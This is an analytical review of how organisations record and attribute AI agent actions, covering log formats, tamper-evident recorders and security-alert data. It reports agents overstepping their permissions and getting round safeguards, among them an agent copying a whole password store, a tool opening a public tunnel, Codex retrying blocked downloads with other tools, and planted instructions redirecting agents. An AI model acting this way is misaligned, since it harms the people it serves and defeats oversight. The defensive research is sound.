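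A valid token also doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, such as an email. An agent that follows them uses the user's authority for the attacker's purpose. The token and the delegation chain are the same whether the agent is following the user or the attacker, so an investigator also needs to see what the agent read before it acted.

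### Why the model's name is not enough

A model's name identifies a product that many people use at once. If the developer and forty colleagues use the same coding agent, all their records may contain the same model name. The record may not even identify the product reliably. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warn that the provider named in a record may differ from the actual one, because some companies offer other companies' models through the same interface.

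The same model also behaves differently with different tools or a different system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated attacks that swapped the model behind a trusted agent. Identity checks stopped none of these attacks because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same, while comparing the running model with the approved one stopped all of them. The simulation ran in a single process, where the comparison's inputs were trustworthy, so it is weak evidence of how well the check would hold against an attacker who controls the machine. It still shows that an agent's identity doesn't establish its configuration, so a record needs both.

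The person who typed the request isn't always responsible either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user from the operator, which is the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets policy and provides credentials. If company policy allowed coding agents to open credential stores, the developer's name in the record would show whose task it was but not that she was at fault. If an agent runs on a schedule, nobody may have typed a request that day, so the record should name whoever set up or last renewed the schedule.

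### The five recording points

Each recording point can capture only some of these facts about the run, and some points are easier for the agent to interfere with than others.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | Stated plan and reasons | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | Yes, the model generates it |
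| Harness | Prompt, session, tool calls, arguments and results | What programs do after a command starts them | Yes, if it can write to the harness or its files |
| Operating system | Processes, files, connections and account | Prompt, task and session | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Local actions and most encrypted content | Not directly, but it may use a route nobody monitors |
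| Service acted upon | The request as it arrived, the credential and the result | Everything before the request, and the agent's identity if several share a key | Only if its permissions there extend to the log |

When the agent opens the credential store, nothing leaves the laptop, so the network and the website have no record of it. Only the harness and the operating system do, and an investigator has to combine their records.

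Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records about itself can be useful, but argue that such records can't settle a dispute with a third party. They want services and tools to record each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) proposes that the platform running the log sign each entry, so that an agent can't forge entries about itself without the platform's key. Sharif allows agents with weak or no cryptographic identity to keep their own records, and recommends an independent recorder for the rest.

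Sharif adds that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or change records. This is true of a gateway if the agent is the only suspect, but less convincing if the company that runs the gateway is also a suspect, for instance because it gave the agent too much access. In that case, the service's log or a checkpoint held by an outsider is better evidence.

### Matching records from different places

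Investigators learn more from two independent records than from either alone, and they often learn the most when the records disagree. If the operating system recorded a program opening the credential store but the harness log has no matching tool call, the program acted outside the harness, or somebody removed the harness record. If the harness recorded a successful command but the operating system recorded no matching process, the harness record may be false. Comparing two copies of the same harness log, one on the laptop and one in the SIEM, can reveal a later edit to one of them but not this kind of discrepancy.

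Records are easiest to match when they all carry the same identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a trace identifier that travels with each request, so that the user's prompt, the agent's action and the service's response all contain it. Each record also identifies the event that led to it. But a program that can choose its own trace identifier can copy one from another run, so a service should log the identifier together with the credential it checked.

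Operating systems don't normally put trace identifiers in their process records. An analyst has to match these records to the agent's actions by machine, process number and time, which can produce wrong matches. If two clocks differ by 2 seconds while an agent takes 10 actions a second, an event could belong to any of about 20 actions before it or 20 after it. A harness that records the process number and start time of each process it launches removes most of this ambiguity.

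Matching also fails if one party refuses to take part. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture doesn't handle a hostile service that declines to record what it did, or an operator that controls every role and colludes across them.

### A complete record of the credential-store step

A gateway on the developer's laptop could write the record below for the agent's third action. The values are invented. The gateway forwards tool calls, so it is part of the harness, but it runs under its own account, which the agent can't use.

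| Field | Value | What an analyst loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and run | Record 3 of run 7f2c | Which session acted, and in what order |
| Time | Started 10:14:03.4, written 10:14:04.1 | Whether the record was prompt |
| Recorder | Gateway on laptop 114 | Whether the agent wrote about itself |
| Agent | Coding agent on laptop 114, version 2.3.1 | Which software to examine or stop |
| Model | Name and version that the provider returned | Whether a change of model played a part |
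| Configuration | Fingerprints of the system prompt and tool list | Whether this was the approved setup |
| Person | Developer D-27 | On whose authority the agent ran |
| Delegation chain | D-27, then run 7f2c | Whether a sub-agent was involved |
| Task | Link to the prompt about the login fault | What D-27 asked for |
| Preceding input | Links to the project file and test output | Where a planted instruction could have come from |
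| Action | Shell tool, script that decrypts browser data | What the agent did |
| Target | Browser credential store, one entry | How sensitive the action was |
| Permission in force | Read project files and run tests, until 11:00 | Whether the action was within bounds |
| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed to it |
| Policy decision | Allowed, no gateway rule applied | Whether a control failed or didn't exist |
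| Outcome | Script finished without an error | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Process | Number 8812, started 10:14:03.4 | The link to the EDR alert |
| Content | Encrypted command and output, stored elsewhere | The exact text, if someone disputes it |
| Protection | Fingerprint of record 2, gateway's signature | Whether anyone changed the log |

An analyst with this record can match the process number to the EDR alert and attribute the decryption to run 7f2c, which was working for D-27. She can also see that the permission covered project files and tests, and that nobody approved anything more. If the company requires approval before an agent opens a credential store, the agent broke that rule, and the gateway had no control to enforce it.

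She still can't be sure why the agent did it. The "preceding input" field lists what the model had received, but the harness can't identify which part of it led to the action. If the project file contained a planted instruction, the link would help her find it, which would give her a plausible cause but no proof.

The gateway can write this record only after the script finishes, so the record may never exist if the laptop crashes first or the script shuts down the gateway. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif therefore requires a record of the decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another record of the outcome afterwards. Sharif also requires every record to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. That label is only the recorder's claim, but if a timestamping authority signed the decision record, an analyst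 can test the label by checking that the timestamp is earlier than the EDR's time for the action.

### How the draft formats compare

Several people have proposed standard formats for such records. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes a small signed record that an auditor can check offline. Sahu's and Sharif's proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individual drafts like these are not standards. The IETF describes Internet-Drafts as work in progress, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft indicates the status its author hopes it will reach.

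The drafts are also changing quickly. The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft had no field for whether the recorder wrote a record before or after the action, but version 01, from August, requires one. Sahu's was at version 00 in August. Kühlewind and Birkholz's reached version 01 in September and describes an architecture with sample records rather than a finished format. Anyone building on these drafts will need the current versions, which are on the IETF's site.

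Developers use OpenTelemetry's conventions for a different purpose, to find faults and measure performance. Some products already use the conventions. Claude Code sets many of the fields itself, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company. But OpenTelemetry still labels the agent conventions "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and OpenTelemetry has since moved those fields to a separate repository.

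| Information | Sharif | Sahu | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Mandatory, with version | Optional | Identifier, name and version where available |
| Run or session | Mandatory | No field | Conversation identifier where available |
| Person who gave the task | No general field | Optional | No field |
| Model | Optional | No field | Where available |
| Tool arguments | Fingerprint only | Mandatory details, preferably without content | Field for the arguments |
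| Decision and outcome | Mandatory outcome and time of writing | Success or failure, decision in the details | Error type if the operation failed |
| Recorder | Mandatory if it isn't the agent | Signer's public key | No field |
| Link to previous record | Mandatory fingerprint | Mandatory fingerprint after the first | Place in the trace, no fingerprint |
| Signature | Optional | Mandatory | No field |

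The most serious gap is that none of the three formats requires the record to identify the person who gave the task, even by a pseudonym. Sharif's format has an optional field for a human who overrides the agent, but it doesn't cover a user who starts it. Sahu's has an optional field for the user, but Sahu warns that the signer only asserts its value unless the organisation connects it to an identity system. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* makes the same criticism of OpenTelemetry, whose fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it. By Nian and colleagues' proposition, a record with only the mandatory fields can't show whether any rule about who may give an agent a task was followed.

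An organisation can add the missing fields, but it should check what the signature covers. Sahu excludes unrecognised extra fields from a record's signature. The next record's fingerprint covers them, so an extra field in the newest record is unprotected until the recorder writes the next record. A run identifier is safer inside the "details" field, which the signature covers. Field names will also differ between organisations unless they agree on them, which makes it harder to follow a delegation chain between companies.

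### What privacy and volume cost the investigator

Such detailed records create a risk because they collect sensitive material in one place. Prompts may contain customer data, command output may contain passwords, and the model's reasoning text may repeat both. An intruder who can read the log of the credential-store step might learn the password without opening the store. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection rules and say they haven't established which privacy measures would preserve enough detail for an audit.

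Sharif responds by prohibiting raw inputs and outputs in the log and storing fingerprints instead. This also saves space, but an investigator can use a fingerprint only to confirm a text she already has. Under this format, the record of the third action would contain the name of the shell tool and a fingerprint of its arguments. To tell whether the agent had opened a credential store or listed a folder, she would need the original text from another system, if anyone had kept it.

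Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse fingerprints holds for long, unpredictable text but not for short codes. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, and anyone can compute all their fingerprints in less than a second. Mixing in a secret random value prevents this, but an investigator then needs the secret too.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting tool output, which preserves the text but lets only a chosen auditor read it. However, automated SOC rules can't search the encrypted text, and an analyst who gets an alert at night may have to wait for the person with the key. If that person loses the key, the content is gone. Keeping the logs readable but restricting access also delays attribution when the analyst on duty lacks permission. A reasonable compromise is to let every analyst see the fields that identify the run, the person and the target, but require a second person's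 approval to open the prompt and output.

Keeping text for a limited time reduces the harm from a leak, but an organisation may discover an intrusion after it has deleted the relevant text. If it keeps the small identifying fields for longer than the content, an investigator could still establish which run acted and for whom, though perhaps not what the person had asked for. When the law requires a particular record to be deleted, Sharif replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and original fingerprint and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone has no listed field for who ordered the deletion, so someone could destroy evidence and claim to be meeting a privacy request.

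The size of a log depends mostly on how much of the model's working context each record includes. Elastic's 13 million tool-call events, which span two months, would take up 26 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Adding 200 kilobytes of context to each event would bring the total to about 2.6 terabytes. Much of that context would be repeated, because a harness usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with every call. Storing each message once and linking to it avoids most of the repetition, but losing one message then leaves a gap in every record that links to it.

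Selective capture goes further and omits some material. The reasoning text is probably the best part to omit, because it is the model's own account and therefore weak evidence, though it can help an investigator decide where to look. Omitting the prompt does more damage, since the investigator may then be unable to tell the developer's request from an attacker's. Some organisations may prefer to capture full content only after an alert, but by then the agent has already read whatever led it to the credential store. A short rolling buffer, which keeps everything for a few days and saves the relevant part when an alert fires, would cover that earlier period, but it wouldn't help with an intrusion that nobody notices for a month.

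## Experiments with protected logging for agents

Researchers have built several working recorders for agent actions and consistently measured little added time from protecting the logs. It is less certain whether the logs help anyone attribute an action, because the researchers mostly tested their own systems against attacks those systems were meant to detect.

### A checkpoint in front of every tool call

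Nian and colleagues place Aegis at the top of their four-level integrity scale. Aegis sits between the model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and checks the call against the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision.

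Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds (ms) per call. The delay exceeded 14.7 ms for one call in twenty and 23.1 ms for one in a hundred. At the median delay, a run of 500 tool calls would take about 4 seconds longer. Nian and colleagues put a model's response time at 1 to 30 seconds, so 500 responses would take between about 8 minutes and 4 hours, and few users would notice the extra 4 seconds.

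Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, which included planted instructions, unauthorised tool use and data theft. The researchers chose these attacks, so the result doesn't show how often Aegis would miss attacks they didn't think of. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, blocking every one would only give 95% confidence that Aegis misses fewer than about 6% of attacks.

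On 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads, Aegis raised six false alarms (1.2%). For a large organisation, this may matter more than the delay. At Elastic's rate of roughly 200 tool calls per machine per day, it would mean 2.4 false alarms a day per machine, or about 2,600 across 1,100 machines. The rate on Elastic's real traffic would differ, and might be much lower, but a SOC could not review alarms on anything like that scale.

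These results cover blocking and speed, not attempts to alter the log. Aegis records which program made a call and in which session, but not the full delegation chain.

### A scan of six open-source projects

To find out how ready existing agents are for an audit, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan was done with Agent Audit, another of their own tools, which searches source code for security flaws without running it. Agent Audit produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings concern agent tools that don't check the input the model supplies. An attacker who influences the model could use such a tool to run commands or send data out.

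The total probably overstates the number of real flaws, since only 134 findings fell in the tool's highest confidence tier. Some of the six are also research projects that few companies would deploy, such as MLAgentBench, a benchmark for machine-learning experiments.

Nian and colleagues use the security flaws measured by the scan as indirect evidence about auditability. They argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records, and that one whose agents don't authenticate each other can't show who was responsible. The argument about authentication is convincing, because any agent in such a system could pose as another. The argument about tool inputs is weaker. A tool that runs any command it receives can still log each command exactly, and that log would be valuable after an attack. A tool that checks its input carefully may log nothing.

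Nian and colleagues accept that the scan doesn't measure auditability end to end, and they list predicting logging gaps from source code as an open problem. A more direct test would be to run each project on some tasks and count how many of the fields needed by an investigator appear in its log.

### Tampering with three prototype logs

Three other groups did attack their own logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran the most systematic tests on their prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder. They simulated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds and added one protection at a time to see which attacks each one detected. Besides the edits, deletions and forks described earlier, they swapped neighbouring records, and the hash chain alone detected all ten swaps. The chain's one gap was the last record. Adding a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 records closed that gap, because the recorder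 had already committed to the last record's fingerprint when it sealed the batch. Unaltered logs raised no false alarms.

The result for the last record depends on the sealed fingerprint surviving. An intruder who controls the machine can delete the end of the log along with its fingerprints, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this requires a copy stored elsewhere.

Nguyen and Husain found the same weakness in their Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), which keeps a signed, hash-chained log of each allowed action. In a short test, they changed the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and the fingerprint of the arguments in log records, and forged a signature. Their checking program caught every change at the altered record. It didn't catch the deletion of records from the end of the log, because nothing showed how long the log should be. The omission is easy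 to fix, since Schneier and Kelsey's closing record addressed this problem in 1998.

ATI's log also flags any request that reads private data from two offices of the same organisation, since colluding agents might combine the data. This rule flagged the simulated collusion, but it also flags honest tasks that need data from both offices, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the two cases look identical in the log. An analyst could use the log to identify which agent to ask about, but not to determine whether it had done anything wrong.

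Du and Chen measured how tampering affects an investigator's conclusion. They simulated accidents in a robot facility, where they could calculate who was responsible, and then forged records to frame an innocent participant. They applied the same forgeries to the signed record and to a copy with the same text but no signatures or seals. Their analysis of the unsigned copy identified the innocent participant as responsible in all 450 trials. With the signed record, it rejected every forgery and reached the same conclusion as before the tampering. The two records differed only in their protection, so this is good evidence that protecting a log can affect who gets the blame.

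The Audita system scores each participant's responsibility from 0 to 1 and widens the score to a range when records are missing. Suppose two participants each issued a command that was enough on its own to cause an accident, so each scores 0.5. If someone deletes the record of one command, Audita gives the other participant a range of 0.5 to 1, because the remaining evidence no longer rules out sole responsibility. In 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the true score, and Audita identified the author of every missing message.

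Du and Chen also simulated 600 incidents in which insiders with valid keys tried to frame an innocent participant. Audita identified the attacker every time and never found the innocent participant culpable. However, they derived these attacks from their own theorems. They say the tests show whether the software does what the theorems predict, not how it would fare against other kinds of attack.

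Audita did worse when participants communicated outside the recorded channel. When 31% of their coordination was hidden this way, 15.7% of the responsibility was missing from the analysis, though none of it shifted to innocent participants. Agents on a developer's laptop could exchange instructions through ordinary files, so a recorder that covers only their messages would miss them.

### What protection costs

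The table compares the measured times. "Record" means creating and protecting one log entry.

| System | What the time covers | Time per action | Time for 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Policy decision and record | 8.3 ms (median) | 4.15 s |
| ATI | Identity, configuration and policy checks, and record | 0.174 ms (mean) | 0.087 s |
| Flight Recorder | Record | 0.048 ms (median) | 0.024 s |
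| ATI | Record alone | 0.024 ms (mean) | 0.012 s |

The groups used different machines and workloads, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between Aegis and the others is large, and it probably comes from sending every call to a separate service and waiting for a decision. The fingerprints and signatures themselves take a tiny fraction of a second over a whole run.

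The Flight Recorder's median leaves out the roughly 30 ms it takes, after every hundredth action, to seal the batch and prepare a blockchain transaction. This would add about 0.15 seconds to a run of 500 actions, although a real deployment could do some of the work in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real coding-agent runs and saw the same pattern of overhead, but those runs contained only 38 actions, with no approvals or delegation.

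Protected logs also take little storage. A Flight Recorder event takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry, so the 13 million events Elastic collected in two months would take about 6.7 gigabytes. Du and Chen report 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident.

The cost of publishing checkpoints on a blockchain depends on the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 transactions on a test network and used them to estimate the fees for logging 100,000 events. With a checkpoint every 100 events, they estimate $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A checkpoint every ten events would raise the cheaper figure to $22.95 but, at one event per second, would cut the unprotected period from 100 seconds to 10. The estimates depend on transaction fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, which both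 fluctuate.

Analysing the evidence can take much longer than recording it. Audita took 0.92 seconds to assign responsibility for an incident with 8 possible causes, and 62.1 seconds for one with 14. The time roughly doubles with each added cause, so 20 causes would take more than an hour (62.1 × 2⁶ = about 3,974 seconds). An investigator examining a run of 500 actions would have to narrow down the possible causes first.

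The timings for ATI and the Flight Recorder don't show how a recorder performs when thousands of agents use it at once. Nguyen and Husain say they didn't measure performance under heavy load and claim only that the overhead per request is small.

### Logging inside the operating system

Heavy load is a bigger problem for operating-system logs, because one tool call can start a program that opens thousands of files. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tested a Linux logger called Nitro under this kind of load. Nitro records system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like open a file or a network connection.

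Many loggers queue system-call records and write them to disk later. Zhao and colleagues use the term "tamper window" for the delay between a system call and its log entry. An intruder who gains full administrator rights during that delay can change the queued record before it is protected. Nitro instead computes a forward-secure MAC inside the kernel as soon as it creates the record, so the record is unprotected only during that short calculation. Its security rests on the assumption that no intruder can take over the machine that quickly. An intruder can still delete the record, because it may wait in memory before reaching the disk, but an auditor can detect the deletion.

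This design also deals with a subtler way to delete the end of a log. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stores a readable MAC beside each record. An intruder can delete the latest records and replace the current MAC with an older one, and the shortened log will still pass the check. Nitro prevents this by encrypting the MACs it stores. It stores one only occasionally, but often enough to help an auditor find which part of an altered log is still genuine.

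Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with other loggers on standard benchmark programs. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on more realistic workloads. It lost almost no records, while the others lost 31% to 98% under the same conditions. QuickLog2, one of the other loggers, used 15.9% to 895.1% as much processor time as the programs it was recording.

A log can still pass every check if a busy logger drops a record before protecting it, whereas a record dropped afterwards leaves a gap that looks like tampering. An organisation should therefore measure how many records its logger loses on a busy machine before relying on the log's signatures.

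Nitro gets some of its speed from short records, which averaged 24 bytes in one benchmark, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit program. It also gives each processor core its own key, so cores don't have to wait for each other. Zhao and colleagues first tried adding the same protection to eAudit, a fast logger, but this increased its processing overhead about 5.8 times and its record losses about 35 times. Adding signatures to an organisation's existing log collector may therefore work badly, even if the signatures are quick to compute.

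Nitro's benchmarks didn't include AI agents, so its loss rate on a laptop running several of them is unknown. Like other forward-secure schemes, Nitro also offers no guarantee against an agent that has administrator rights from the start.

### Attribution when the log is missing or incomplete

Nian and colleagues also tried to identify which agent wrote each part of a text without using a log. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly changes how a model chooses its words, following a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the right information can look for these patterns in the text and estimate where one agent's contribution ends and the next begins. With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

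In a harder test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers. They report "agent-level attribution" of 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0 to 4.17% for other methods. This may not be the same measure as the token accuracy, so it is unclear how far accuracy fell. If the task were to pick one name from four to six, guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, about as often as this method. But the other methods scored far below that, which suggests a stricter measure. Either way, the accuracy is too low for an investigator to accuse anyone on this evidence.

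Even if the method were perfectly accurate, it would only establish which agent wrote a text. Suppose two sub-agents worked on the developer's login fault and only their joint report survived. The method might show which one wrote that the login test now passes, but it couldn't show that either opened the credential store, because decrypting a password leaves no pattern in the wording and the report may not mention it. Nian and colleagues agree that the method can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a rule. The method also has to be running before the incident, and the organisation has to be able to influence the model's word choices, which customers of commercial models usually can't do. An attacker might also be able to remove the pattern by rewriting the text, but the researchers haven't tested this.

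Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on Who&When, a public collection of 184 logs from multi-agent tasks that failed. The logs are unsigned, and the events in them can't be rerun. The reduced version named the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, while a language model reading the same logs did so in 41.3% to 51.1%, depending on the method. These were failed tasks rather than break-ins, but the results suggest that a readable log often isn't enough to find the agent at fault.

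Du and Chen also gave language models records of simulated accidents that no participant had caused. The models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Audita named no one in 300 such accidents. Du and Chen's main model was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, so newer models may do better. Until someone tests them, a SOC that asks a language model who was responsible for an incident should also try it on cases with no culprit.

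### Who chose the attacks, and who read the logs

All five groups tested systems they had built. This is a bigger concern for Aegis's perfect blocking score, which depends on who picked the attacks, than for a hash check, which anyone with the log can repeat. Nguyen and Husain report that ATI's checks raised the share of simulated attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but five language models judged whether each attack was stopped, and four of them were also among the agents under test. Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when no check explains them.

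The researchers also chose most of the tampering to suit the protection under test. They edited, forged or deleted records and then looked for the damage. An intruder might instead stop the recorder, steal its key or act through a program it doesn't cover, but the researchers mostly assumed that these things wouldn't happen.

In the test closest to a SOC's work, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs, then compared keyword searches of plain text with searches of named fields. A keyword search for the policy check on a harmful action returned 79 records, only one of them relevant, while the field search returned just that one. For the delegation behind the action, the keyword search returned 13 records, again with one relevant, and the field search returned no false matches. An analyst would save time with the structured log, but the researchers wrote the queries themselves,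 knowing what they had planted. They also compared their log with plain text files, not with a SIEM that a SOC had already set up to search by field.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that no independent incident responders took part. The other groups also did not measure how quickly SOC analysts could attribute an alert using their logs, or how often analysts would blame the wrong party. A trial could measure both by giving analysts on shift a mix of alerts from agent activity and simulated intrusions, with the harness record available for only half the alerts.

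## What alert data and surveys show about agents in ordinary organisations

Coding agents trigger many security alerts in ordinary organisations, but the published alert data include very few real attacks and no break-in by an organisation's own agent. Most of the data come from security vendors, who sell products for the problem they describe and can count only what triggered an alert. Surveys suggest that most organisations couldn't trace every agent's actions, though some of the headlines overstate the responses.

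### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%) were AI-related. Fishbein calls an alert noise if legitimate activity set off a detection that predates AI agents, and a real attack if a compromise was confirmed. An exposure is activity that puts the organisation at risk without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off.

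Intezer's platform also either closed each alert without showing it to an analyst, flagged it for follow-up or escalated it to a person.

| Sorted by | Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| What happened | Exposure | 5.8% | 4,230 |
| What happened | Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |
| Platform's response | Closed automatically | 81.7% | 59,600 |
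| Platform's response | Flagged for follow-up | 12.9% | 9,400 |
| Platform's response | Escalated to a person | 5.4% | 3,900 |

Much of the noise comes from routine activity. The official installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off a ransomware rule at several customers. At one customer, a single detection produced 55% of all the alerts that the platform rated critical, because a coding agent was setting up a developer's command-line environment. The cases in which agents exposed secrets or machines are more worrying. To get a single access token, one agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store into a temporary file. In another case, an AI code editor opened a tunnel from the user's machine to the public internet.

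The platform left about 13,400 alerts open. At most 4,250 of these could have been exposures or attacks, so at least two-thirds were noise. The platform rated 79.8% of alerts benign but closed 81.7%, so it closed at least 1,400 that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Fishbein doesn't explain why, or say how many of the 4,230 exposures were among the closed alerts.

### What a silencing rule would lose

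Based on Intezer's figures, a SOC rule that closed every AI-related alert would remove 68,700 false alarms, but it would also hide 4,230 exposures and about 15 attacks. It would shorten the full queue of 16.9 million alerts by only 0.43%, which is too little to justify missing them.

Analysts could instead read every alert. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would find one exposure for every 86 minutes of reading and one attack for about every 400 hours. Many SOCs would accept spending that long to find an exposure, but not to find an attack. Some exposures also take less time to find without alerts. Fishbein recommends searching directly for agents that run without permission prompts, unauthorised tunnels and risky grants of account access.

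A narrower rule could close only the alerts where an agent had started the program involved. This would keep alerts about phishing emails, but it would still hide those about the copied password store and the tunnel. It would also hide alerts about an agent that an attacker had taken over, which are probably the ones a SOC most needs to see.

Silencing individual detections is safer, provided someone checks each one first. For the noisiest detections in Intezer's data, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign, so silencing one would lose between 1 and 23 non-benign alerts in every 100. For another detection, only 37% of alerts were benign, so silencing it would lose 63 in every 100. That detection looks for ClickFix, a trick in which an attacker persuades a user to paste in a harmful command, and it often fired on coding agents running without permission prompts.

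A SOC could also lower an alert's severity without closing it, but this helps only if someone still reads low-severity alerts. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, which draws on more than 25 million alerts, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on endpoints, began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational.

### Weak points in Intezer's figures

The AI-related group includes installers, coding agents, staff connecting AI apps to company accounts, and phishing emails that merely use an AI company's name. The attacks that Fishbein describes as real were phishing of this kind. One email used a supposed contract with Anthropic to support a fake payment request, and another posed as an invitation to advertise through Google's Gemini. The 0.02% therefore doesn't measure how often agents attack. Fishbein found no compromise caused by an organisation's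 own agent, although such break-ins do happen. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The categories aren't entirely consistent either. Fishbein defines a real attack as a confirmed compromise, but the examples of real attacks include a phishing email, which is only an attempt. They also include the code editor Cursor copying a program's memory. Copying memory is a known way to steal credentials, but Fishbein thinks this was probably an attempt at debugging.

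The count of zero depends on every label being right. If 0.1% of the alerts labelled as noise were really attacks, Intezer would have missed about 69, more than four times the number it found. Fishbein's examples rely mostly on process trees, software signatures and command text, which don't show whether an agent was following planted instructions. Fishbein reports no independent check of the labels, and the alerts aren't public.

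Intezer has a commercial interest in these findings, because many false alarms with a few serious exposures hidden among them give companies a reason to buy automated triage. The counts may still be right, and Sophos's data support at least the finding that ordinary agent work triggers old detection rules.

Fishbein says that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. June's figure was therefore 7.85 times February's, which means average growth of about 67% a month over four monthly steps. The study also reports 18-fold growth in six months. At 67% a month, volume would grow about 13-fold in five steps and 22-fold in six, so the two figures are compatible if the second covers a longer period. But Fishbein chose February to June because reporting was stable across regions in those months. A longer period must include less reliable months, and some of the 18-fold rise may come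 from data that Intezer had not been collecting before.

Fishbein applies the 685% once to the AI share of all alerts and once to the number of AI-related alerts. Both can be true only if the total number of alerts stayed the same. Intezer also took on new customers during the study, which would raise the number of alerts even if no customer used agents more, so a rise in the share would be better evidence of a real change. On either reading, growth of 67% a month is slower than the study's closing claim that volume was "doubling and tripling month over month", though single months may have reached that.

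The difference matters to a SOC planning its staffing. If the share really grew by 67% a month and kept doing so, it would rise from 0.43% to about 9% in six months, and reading every AI-related alert would take a lot of analysts' time.

### A week of Windows data from Sophos

Sophos counted machines, whereas Intezer counted alerts. In Sophos's seven days of data from June 2026, a machine that tripped a rule 500 times counts the same as one that tripped it once. This prevents one noisy laptop from dominating the results, but the figures don't measure an analyst's workload.

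Of the rule hits that led Sophos to block something an agent had started, 56.2% were for credential access, 28.8% were for execution (running suspicious commands or programs), and 4.1% came from programs that few other machines had run. Sophos also has silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. Of the hits on these rules, 38.5% were for evading detection and 34.0% were for command and control, meaning traffic that resembles an intruder's remote control of a machine. An agent that calls a service over the network can easily match a command-and-control rule.

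GStack, a widely used set of add-on skills for coding agents, may explain much of the credential figure. The rule against decrypting browser data accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits, and Sophos's example of such a hit involves GStack. If GStack's developers changed how it logs in to websites, the share could fall sharply without any change in agents' general behaviour.

Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines, but its percentages are consistent with a very small sample. The four credential rules have shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The shares of the three largest categories of blocked activity match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, so these totals are only a guess. If the total for blocked activity was 73, the largest category's 56.2% share would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage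 points.

Sophos calls its data a first pass and warns against hard conclusions. It also says "the trend line is clear", but one week of data can't establish a trend.

In one case in the Sophos data, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tried to download an installer for the programming language Python from its official website. It used a Windows tool meant for managing security certificates, which can also fetch files, and Sophos blocked it. A second later, Codex tried to save the file somewhere else, and Sophos blocked that too. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations, then switched within seconds to a Windows tool meant for background file transfers. A different rule blocked that attempt.

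Intruders often use tools already on the machine, because a SOC is less likely to notice them than new software. A simple malicious script usually fails when a rule blocks it, but a person at a keyboard looks for another way. Analysts could therefore treat a change of tool after a block as a sign of a human attacker. That sign is now weaker, because Codex also switched tools after a block, to install ordinary software. Sophos says that harmless agents do this routinely, though the Codex case is its only detailed example.

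### Tune the old rules, or keep them firing?

Fishbein mainly advises tuning the old detections so that a developer who runs a coding agent doesn't trigger a highest-severity alert. Such alerts contribute to alert fatigue, which makes analysts more likely to miss the tunnel or the copied password store.

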